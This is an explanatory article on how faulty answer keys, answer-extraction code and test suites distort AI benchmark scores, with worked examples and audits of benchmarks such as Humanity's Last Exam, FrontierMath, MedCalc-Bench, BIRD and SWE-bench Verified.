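# Errors in AI evaluation results: faulty answer keys, faulty answer extraction, and how strictly to grade agents

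## From a model's response to a benchmark score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give a model to measure what it can do. Each item has a reference answer, and together these answers make up the answer key. A program compares the model's responses with the key and reports a score, usually the percentage it counted as correct. Companies cite these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. Most benchmarks today test large language models, which take in text and produce text, or agents, which are language models that operate other software.

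A benchmark score depends on the model, the answer key, and how the grading code processes the model's text. An error in the key or the code changes the score even when the model stays the same.

### One question from start to finish

In one item of RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model must pick the total length of an IP packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet. The header is 20 bytes long and the payload is 32 bytes, and the options are (A) 84, (B) 52, (C) 60 and (D) 72. The answer key lists C.

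The evaluation code places the question in a prompt, the complete text that the model receives. For questions of this kind, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used a template that begins with an instruction to reply with the option letter directly. The question and the choices follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer:" for the model to continue from.

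The model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Settings control how random each choice is, how long the response can be, and which strings of characters (stop sequences) end it early. The simplest response would be the letter B alone, but the model may write several sentences of arithmetic first, or write "52 bytes" without giving a letter.

Next comes the grader, the whole procedure that turns a response into a mark. Its extractor has to find the final answer inside the response. Berriche and colleagues print one such extractor for multiple-choice questions. It searches upward from the last line for "Answer:" followed by a letter; failing that, for a line that consists of one letter; then for a line that begins with A, B, C or D and has no closing bracket after it; then for any of the four letters standing alone. On a bare "B" this works. Take the response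 "Adding 20 and 32 gives 52 bytes, so the answer is B", though. It has no colon after "answer" and no line with a single letter, so the code as printed falls through to the rule about first letters and returns A, for "Adding". (They used this extractor only for comparison. For their own standardized scores they had an LLM judge, a language model that grades, read the responses.)

An extractor can also fail to find a readable answer, so the grader needs a fallback rule for those responses. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, describe multiple-choice scoring rules as an extractor plus a fallback, and call the share of responses that reach the fallback the "non-compliance rate". A fallback can mark the response wrong, pick an option at random, or pick the option whose spelling is closest to the model's response. The last two can give a model a point for an answer it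 never gave.

If the extractor does return an answer, the matcher decides whether it agrees with the reference answer. For letters, it compares two characters. Numbers and free text are harder to match. For example, the *Log Viewer* page in the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers.

Suppose the code correctly reads the response to the packet question as B. B is right, because the internet standard that defines the packet's length field counts header and data together, and 20 plus 32 is 52. At least half of the models whose answers Berriche and colleagues could read chose B. But the key has C, so a response of B earns nothing, even though the prompt, the model and the grader all worked. This is missed credit, a correct response marked wrong. A model that answered 60 bytes would have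 received false credit, a point for a wrong or missing response.

Finally, the code adds up the marks and divides by the number of questions. Some benchmarks leave unreadable responses out of that number, which inflates the score of a model that often produces them. If a benchmark has several tasks (RedSage-Bench has five), someone also has to choose a rule for combining their scores.

### The pipeline as a formula

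Berriche and colleagues write the whole process as a set of nested functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The steps in the formula run from the inside out. D is the dataset, with its questions and answer key. P turns the questions into prompts. I, for inference, runs the model m on those prompts and returns responses. E extracts and marks the answers, and A aggregates the marks into the benchmark score S. In the paper, every symbol except m has a subscript for the benchmark, since each benchmark has its own version of each step.

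These letters cover nine settings that an evaluator has to fix. P covers the prompt template and the chat formatting. I covers the decoding method (how the model picks each token), the maximum length and the stop sequences. E covers the extraction rule, the scoring rule and the choice of denominator, and A covers the aggregation rule. Berriche and colleagues examined eight benchmarks, for a total of 72 settings, and only 28 of those settings had a documented value that matched the released code.

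In the formula, D reaches E only through the prompts and responses, but E also needs the answer key, which is part of D. In practice, the key goes directly to the grader without passing through the model. The error in the packet question therefore affected the models' marks without affecting their responses.

If the formula is right, a score depends on both the model and the pipeline. In 2023, users noticed that the model LLaMA-65B scored far lower on the public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, than in the LLaMA paper. Both scores were for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the gap to differences in the evaluation software. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer letters and took the highest. HELM, an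 evaluation suite from Stanford, required the model to write the right letter. The leaderboard's software compared probabilities for the full text of each option. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% on the leaderboard. Falcon-40B, a competing model, scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%. LLaMA led by about 8 percentage points with the original code and 7 with HELM, but trailed by about 4 on the leaderboard.

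### Re-scoring and new responses

It is hard to say exactly how much of LLaMA's 15-point drop came from the scoring method, because the programs also worded their prompts a little differently. The leaderboard's software, for instance, put the word "Choices:" before the options. A cleaner test is re-scoring, which means grading the same stored responses again under another rule, so that any change in the score comes from the rule. Re-scoring also takes little compute, because the responses don't have to be generated again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an Inspect command that re-scores the log of an earlier run.

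Re-scoring works for changes to E and A. A change to the prompt or the generation settings requires new responses, which makes the comparison less exact. Random sampling can produce different responses from run to run. A company can also alter a hosted model without changing its public name, and for this reason Berriche and colleagues recorded when they ran each one. A few comparisons fit neither description, such as the MMLU comparison between scoring by option probabilities and scoring by written text, where the two methods start from different outputs.

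Even re-scoring requires a rule that gives the same verdict every time. A grader that guesses at random when it finds no answer, or that uses a language model to reach its verdict, can itself add some variation.

### How grading errors move a score

Let p be a model's true accuracy. Let a be the rate of missed credit, the share of its correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and b the rate of false credit, the share of its other responses that the grader marks right. The correct responses contribute p(1 − a) to the score and the rest contribute (1 − p)b:

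observed accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The same arithmetic describes a medical test that sometimes misses a disease and sometimes reports one that is absent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and show that the observed score is too high when p is below b/(a + b) and too low when p is above it. In their example, a judge rejects 10% of correct responses (a) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (b), so the error changes direction at a true accuracy of 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

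Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B answers 72%, and neither receives any false credit, so b = 0 for both. Model A tends to surround its answers with explanation, and the grader marks 15% of its correct responses wrong. Model B nearly always gives a bare letter, and the grader marks 1% of its correct responses wrong. Model A scores 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, while model B scores 0.72 × 0.99, or about 0.71, and ranks higher despite answering fewer questions correctly.

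| | Model A | Model B | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 72.0% | +8.0 |
| Score if the grader misses 15% of both models' correct responses | 68.0% | 61.2% | +6.8 |
| Score if it misses 15% of A's and 1% of B's | 68.0% | 71.3% | −3.3 |

When both models have the same 15% loss, both scores are badly wrong, but A still leads by most of the true gap. If two models have the same a and b, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). The better model therefore stays ahead as long as a + b is less than 1, though the smaller gap may be lost in the noise of a small benchmark.

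*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof of this and the condition for a reversal. When the grader's error rates differ between the two models, the observed gap is the shrunken true gap plus an extra term. The order reverses if the extra term is larger than the shrunken gap and has the opposite sign. In the example, the extra term is 0.14 × 0.72, or about 10 points in B's favour, while the shrunken gap is 6.8 points in A's favour. The error rates can differ even if the grader treats both models the same on every question. Li notes that it is enough for one model to solve more of the questions whose correct solutions are hard to recognize.

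A much lower grading error rate can reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy. If A's true accuracy is 80% and B's is 79%, and the grader makes no mistakes on B, then A scores lower than B once the grader marks more than one in 80 of A's correct responses as wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which LLM judges reversed the ranking of two real models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge, and 11.5 points lower when Gemma 4 31B was. Both judges were far worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen.

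Someone who knows a and b can correct the observed score by subtracting b and dividing the result by (1 − a − b). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It restores model A's score from 0.68 to 0.80, but it requires the grader's error rates on A's own responses. An evaluator who measured the grader on B's responses and reused that 1% for A would move A's score only to about 0.69, and B would still lead. In Fiedler's biology data, correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse, and with Mistral Large as the judge it put Gemma 3 33 points behind.

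Even a grader with high overall accuracy can have very different error rates under different prompt wordings. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in responses to differently worded prompts. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one wording to 33.3% under another. These two rates are rough estimates, since each wording had only 48 responses and the reference labels came from another language model.

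### Two audits of released benchmarks

In 2026 two groups searched published benchmarks for errors like these. Berriche and colleagues, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions. They ran 10 models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four open-weight general models, and four models specialized for security work. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline once from the documentation and once from the released code, and recorded where the two differed. Where possible, they then changed one setting at a time. They re-scored the existing responses if the setting applied after generation, and generated new responses if it applied before.

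They also ran every model through their own common pipeline, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Since GPT-5.4 was one of the models under test, they had Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the responses of the nine models other than itself on 22 of the tasks, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. When they could not isolate an effect, they report how far an affected model fell below the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence, because the model might have done worse anyway.

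Hasan and Lwowski focused more narrowly on the fallback. They chose eight benchmarks that combine images with text, on subjects including factory inspection, medicine and mathematics, and five open models small enough to run on a single 16 GB graphics card. They generated the models' responses without randomness, stored them, and ran each benchmark's own released scoring code on them. In the main comparison, they replaced one fallback with another and changed nothing else.

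Human readers labelled what the models had actually answered. They saw the question, the options and the response, but not the answer key or the scorers' verdicts. Two readers agreed on 38 of the 40 responses that both labelled, and an LLM judge matched the human label on 127 of 130. Those 130 responses all come from one yes-or-no benchmark about industrial defects and from the two models that most often failed to give a clean letter there. They are good evidence of how graders treat such responses, but weak evidence of how common such responses are. The choice of small models matters for the same reason. On that benchmark, the other three models always gave a clean letter, so changing the fallback did not change their scores.

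## Wrong answer keys in question-and-answer benchmarks

Adding two numbers shows that the key for the packet question in RedSage-Bench is wrong. Most faulty reference answers are harder to spot, and sometimes the stored answer is reasonable.

### How reference answers go wrong

Answer keys written by experts can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. One of them concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects each one. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model fills both roles. The key gave a rate below 1, on the reasoning that graphics chips run the two passes with different code and get slightly different numbers. This hardware effect is real, but the question was about theory. *HLE-Verified*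 (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the answer to exactly 1, because the algorithm accepts a token with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), and that ratio is 1 when the models are identical.

A question can also have two fair readings while the key accepts only one. In the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, an agent translates an English question into a SQL database query, and the grader compares the query's result with that of a reference query. One question asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis". Jin and Zhu (2026) point out in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* that two tables in the medical database have a diagnosis column, and nothing in the question indicates which one to use. An annotator who already has a query in mind can easily overlook the second reading.

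Some questions have no answer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found such questions in MedCalc-Bench, which gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a standard medical score. One question asks for the sodium level corrected for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar is low. The correction doesn't apply, so the model should decline to answer, but the answer key gives a number. A language model, GPT-3.5, matched the patients to the calculations, and no clinician chose this pairing.

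Answer keys can also become outdated. In OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, a debtor can protect up to $4,450 of a car's value under one federal provision. The legal figure rose to $5,025 in April 2025. OpenExempt's answers remain correct because each task supplies the rules to apply, but a benchmark that asked for the current exemption from memory would have started to penalize up-to-date models that month. Outdated facts are probably a smaller problem than plain mistakes, at least in HLE. Zhai and colleagues include a category for problems that accepted theory has overturned, and it was not the most common fault in the questions in any of the five subjects they tabulated.

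Finally, errors spread when benchmark builders reuse existing questions. BIRD Mini-Dev takes its 500 questions from BIRD's larger development set and carries over that set's mistakes. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotator's note equates this with "K-12", so the reference query also counts kindergarten pupils.

Copying can even make a correct answer wrong. LegalBench took tax questions and their answers from an older dataset, SARA, but supplied only excerpts of the law. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes an item whose excerpt leaves out the tax rates, so the old answer no longer follows from the text the model receives. The Stanford AI Lab traced errors in ThaiExam, a benchmark made from Thai school and professional exams, to text-recognition software that had misread the Thai numeral seven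 (๗) as three (๓).

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Extraction errors are unlikely because the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. Version 1 had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

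Epoch AI's first repairs, in January 2026, fixed just two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-scored stored solutions and found that only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch ran the corrected problem again on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting got it right. Each of the tier's 48 private problems is worth about 2 points, so the two faults had lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about 4 points and had not affected most other models' scores.

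Epoch then reviewed the whole benchmark with the help of AI. A notice of 11 May on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch released a revised version on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, it fixed 123 problems and dropped five. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 and dropped seven. In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, a larger share than the May notice had reported, and 338 problems remain.

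Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new model rankings as "similar" to the earlier ones and the scores as "higher across the board". It gives no rank correlation, so some models may have swapped places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (Digital Applied, 2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards, compares scores before and after the benchmark's revision. In its table, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rises from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and Google's AI co-mathematician rises from 48% to about 76%. The co-mathematician's earlier run had no cap on computing power, unlike the other models' runs.

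Some of GPT-5.5's rise probably came from the new run itself or from different settings. Digital Applied attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. A score of 35% on 48 private problems is 17 correct answers, and 72.5% of the 41 private problems in version 2 is about 30. GPT-5.5 therefore gained 12 or 13 correct answers, but Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Removing faulty problems explains a little of the rise, since 17 correct answers out of 41 would be 41%. For the corrections to explain the rest, GPT-5.5 would have to solve practically every corrected problem but only about 60% of the others.

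### Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions without changes. Two expert teams independently corrected the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled on a final version of each, which produced 1,143 revised questions. They left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

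Some of the 1,143 revised HLE questions had a correct answer key and a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect a score. Where the answer itself was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. In biology and medicine, incorrect answers made up 97% of the answer faults.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, with five responses per question. The last two columns of the table cover only questions where they had changed the problem or the answer.

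| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
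| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model's overall score rose by 8 to 12 points, and the overall ranking stayed the same. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

The models' average on the changed questions rose from 14% to 48%. That is higher than their 40% average on the full revised set, so the faulty questions seem to have been easier than the rest once corrected. HLE's selection method could explain this. HLE included a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, and a correct answer to an easy question is marked as a failure if the key is wrong.

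Keeping only the questions that models fail can increase the share of questions with wrong keys. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and models can correctly answer 90% of the questions, they will fail about 95 of the 950 questions with correct keys. They will also fail nearly all of the other 50, because a correct response doesn't match the key. The filter then keeps about 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the candidates.

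The high scores may overstate the models' ability, because AI models helped check the questions and propose repairs, and some of the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. The uncertain questions may also be lowering the average on the full set.

### Answer keys written by a language model

The MedCalc-Bench answer key came from an automated process. GPT-3.5 paired patient notes with 55 medical calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts put those facts into the formulas. Errors could enter at any step. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice.

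Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test questions in two ways. They first showed another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each label and the record of how it was produced. Gemini flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as likely errors in at least four of five runs. They then had Gemini recompute every score from the notes alone. It reached a stable answer on 887 questions. The new answer differed from the old label by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance on 220 of these, and Gemini found that the notes did not support any answer on another 66. Together these make up 286 questions, or 27% of the test set. The true figure could well be higher, since the 160 questions without a stable answer were presumably the hard ones.

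Three physicians, all co-authors, then worked out the answers to 50 questions, in most cases without seeing either label. The recomputed labels agreed with the physicians on 37 of the 50 (74%), and the original labels agreed with them on 10 (20%). Ye and colleagues had picked these questions from those with the largest disagreements, so the 20% is not an estimate of the original key's overall accuracy. Only one physician reviewed each question, but if their answers were right, the recomputed labels were still wrong on 13 of the 50 and are not a gold standard.

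When Ye and colleagues graded four frontier models against the original labels, the scores ranged from 62.5% to 69.4%. They estimate that these labels understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. The estimate relies mostly on Gemini's labels and leaves out the questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed, so it probably overstates the models' accuracy somewhat.

Developers also use answer keys to train models, and the old key made training less effective. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that match a reference answer. They used the original labels for one copy and the recomputed labels for the other, and kept everything else the same. Both copies began at 28% on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%, and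 the other averaged 38.4%.

### Database queries and written policies

Jin and Zhu found even higher error rates in text-to-SQL benchmarks. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and human SQL experts decided each case. They found errors in 263 of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries are public (62.8%). An earlier team had found only 161 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. The errors in Spider 2.0-Snow remained after the makers of Spider 2.0 had checked their examples twice, correcting 45% in the first round and only 5% in the second.

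In both BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, more than half of the faulty items arose because an annotator misunderstood the data. For example, BIRD's student club database can have several budget rows for one event, and some reference queries don't add them up. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one query for weather near a given point swaps latitude and longitude. The counts of faulty items also include ambiguous questions, which made up about 30% of the faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev, so they are not directly comparable with counts of wrong answers alone.

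To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL dropped from first to seventh and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set (1 means the same order), but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected version. With only 16 agents, the 0.32 is imprecise and compatible with a true correlation of about 0.7, though noise alone would not easily explain OpenSearch-SQL's nine-place drop.

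Xiao and Cai looked at nine benchmarks in which a model has to apply a written policy to a case. Their clearest example is RuleArena Tax, where a program computes the reference answers. The tax form tells the filer to enter zero if the result of one subtraction is negative, but the program leaves this step out. In one case the result is −$1,090, and the program carries it forward and computes a refund of $387. The taxpayer actually owes $703, so a model that follows the form correctly is marked wrong.

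Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then re-scored the same responses from three models. Accepted answers rose from 241 to 261 for GPT-6 Luna, from 209 to 224 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4.

A wrong reference answer can also end up inside a prompt. OpenExempt gives models the answers to earlier steps as finished work. Some amounts in those answers are too low because the benchmark's program applies an exemption once when its own annotations allow it twice. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, adding assumptions so that each case had one right answer. Haiku solved 50 cases with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 with no amounts. The other two models each solved 65 or 66 with the original amounts and all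 69 with none.

Sometimes the labels contradict each other. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether a recorded series of actions broke a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, and a newer release keeps all of these conflicts. In its test set of 11,545 records, any model that gives the same answer to the same input will fail to match at least 61 labels, which lowers the highest possible score by only about half a point.

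### Why strong models lose the most

If a test of 100 questions has five wrong keys scattered at random, a model that can answer 50 of the questions loses an average of 2.5 points to wrong keys and 50 to its own mistakes. A model that can answer 98 loses an average of 4.9 points to wrong keys and 2 to its own mistakes, so most of its apparent errors are errors in the benchmark. These figures assume that no model matches a wrong key by luck.

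A model that answers every question correctly scores 95. If a model scores 97, it has reproduced at least two of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key in training.

Wrong keys also give more false credit when questions have fewer options. If there are only two, every model that answers a wrongly keyed question incorrectly gets the point. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two AI responses. On test items where another language model had confirmed that the human label was wrong, models trained to follow human preferences disagreed with the label 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

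Near the top of a leaderboard, a few questions with wrong answer keys can change a model's rank by several places. Frontier models score close to perfect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The Stanford AI Lab reports that 88 of 997 questions were flawed, and that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before revision and second from the top afterwards.

Wrong keys may not be the main reason for that jump, though the lab does not break down DeepSeek-R1's rise by cause. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the lab judged about 30 invalid. One had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and about 28 had grading problems, such as a grader that rejects "$4.00" because the key is "4".

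MMLU has a longer history of audits. By 2024, researchers had documented wrong keys in it by hand, but some remain. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed items. That is 1.2% of the questions they used, and the true share could be higher because the count would miss any wrong key that nobody disputed.

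### Why corrections change some rankings and not others

Like other grading errors, wrong answer keys don't change the ranking of models if every model loses the same share of its correct responses. This is probably close to true for FrontierMath. Its answers are often large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has almost no chance of matching a wrong key by accident. The errors mainly lower scores, and they do so for every model that can solve the affected problems. The two problems repaired in January are an exception, because only a few models could solve them.

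Errors in BIRD's key also led to wrong answers getting credit. When Jin and Zhu corrected the questions, an average agent gained credit on 16.4 of the 100 and lost it on 8.0. The effect on an agent's score depended partly on whether it had made the same mistakes as the annotators. In several reference queries, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. CHESS excluded them and got no credit. SFT CodeS-15B got credit on two of these questions for making the annotators' mistake, and its score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections. It is a fine-tuned model, so it may have learned such mistakes from its training data. Jin and Zhu did not test this, but the MedCalc-Bench experiment shows that training on a faulty key can make a model less accurate.

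Whether a corrected answer key changes a ranking also depends on how far apart the models were before the correction. GPT-5.2 gained 8 points more than Gemini 3 Pro on the changed HLE questions, but only about 2 points more on the full set, which was too little to close Gemini's 7-point lead. In RuleArena Tax, Gemma gained 10 more correct answers than Haiku, but Haiku had led by 14, so Gemma still finished 4 behind. The same correction would have put Gemma ahead if Haiku had led by only 9.

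These audits may also miss keys that are wrong in the same way as the models. Most of the audits used AI models to find suspicious keys, usually by looking for places where a model and the key disagree. That works well for keys that reject correct responses, but when a model and the key share an error, they agree, and the model keeps credit for a wrong answer. Some of the score increases after correction may therefore be too large.

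## Faulty tests and reference results in coding and research tasks

A programming task rarely has only one correct solution, so a grader runs tests on a model's code instead of comparing it line by line with a stored solution. Those tests serve as the reference answer. In some research tasks, the model has to re-run a published analysis and report a number from it. The benchmark's makers have to run the analysis themselves to get the reference answer, but software can give different numbers on different runs.

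### Hidden tests as an answer key

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project's maintainers later resolved. Their solution includes the repaired code (the gold patch) and tests for it. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests, and has to write its own patch.

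OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests for each task. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the gold patch, so they show whether the model fixed the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests are regression tests that pass both before and after the gold patch, so they show whether the model broke something that used to work. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

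The maintainers wrote their tests to check one particular change, with their own code in front of them. As a result, the tests don't always suit other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* names four main faults:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify | Missed credit |
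| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a model couldn't reasonably infer | Missed credit |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass | False credit |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Missed credit |

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts are hard to tell apart because in both cases the tests require something the prompt leaves out. Roughly, a test is overly strict if the missing detail is about how to write the code, such as a function's name, and the prompt is underspecified if the detail is about what the code should do. A misleading prompt can also lead to false credit when a model disregards the prompt and writes code that happens to pass the tests.

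### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI already knew about some of these faults in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and released the 500 that looked sound as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

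OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too strict. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the description, and the other 5.1% had other problems.

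In whole tasks, that is 49, 26 and 7, or 82 in total. Those 82 are 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks and 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but probably of a different sort. If o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every correct patch, though they could still be accepting wrong ones.

One task with an overly strict test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read type hints (notes stating that a value is, say, a string). The maintainers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, or without a new function, the test file fails with an import error before any of its tests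 run.

The prompt in the sympy example is underspecified. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a root when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function didn't return it. A model can fix this with a short check, but the maintainers had repaired three separate issues with `nthroot_mod` in one change, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, which the prompt didn't describe.

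### How memorized fixes pass faulty tests

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it included the parameter in its solution.

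GPT-5.2 could do this because Django's code and release notes are public, and developers train models on public code. A model that has memorized the later fix has the details that the prompt leaves out, so it can pass where a model working only from the issue may write a perfectly good patch and fail. If two models are equally good programmers but only one passes 31 faulty tasks from memory, that model will score 6.2 points higher. When faulty tests deny some models more credit than others, they can reverse a ranking.

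Memory may not explain all 31 successes. A model can sometimes guess a function's name from the way a project names its other functions, and OpenAI published the reasoning for only one task. OpenAI also looked for memorization more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini recited the bug report and the corrected line of code. GPT-5 could have given away the answer in its questions, so another model checked the worst cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so how many points memorization adds to a typical score remains unknown.

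OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop as well.

### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audit started from tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject working code but a poor way to find tests that accept broken code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) started from patches that had passed.

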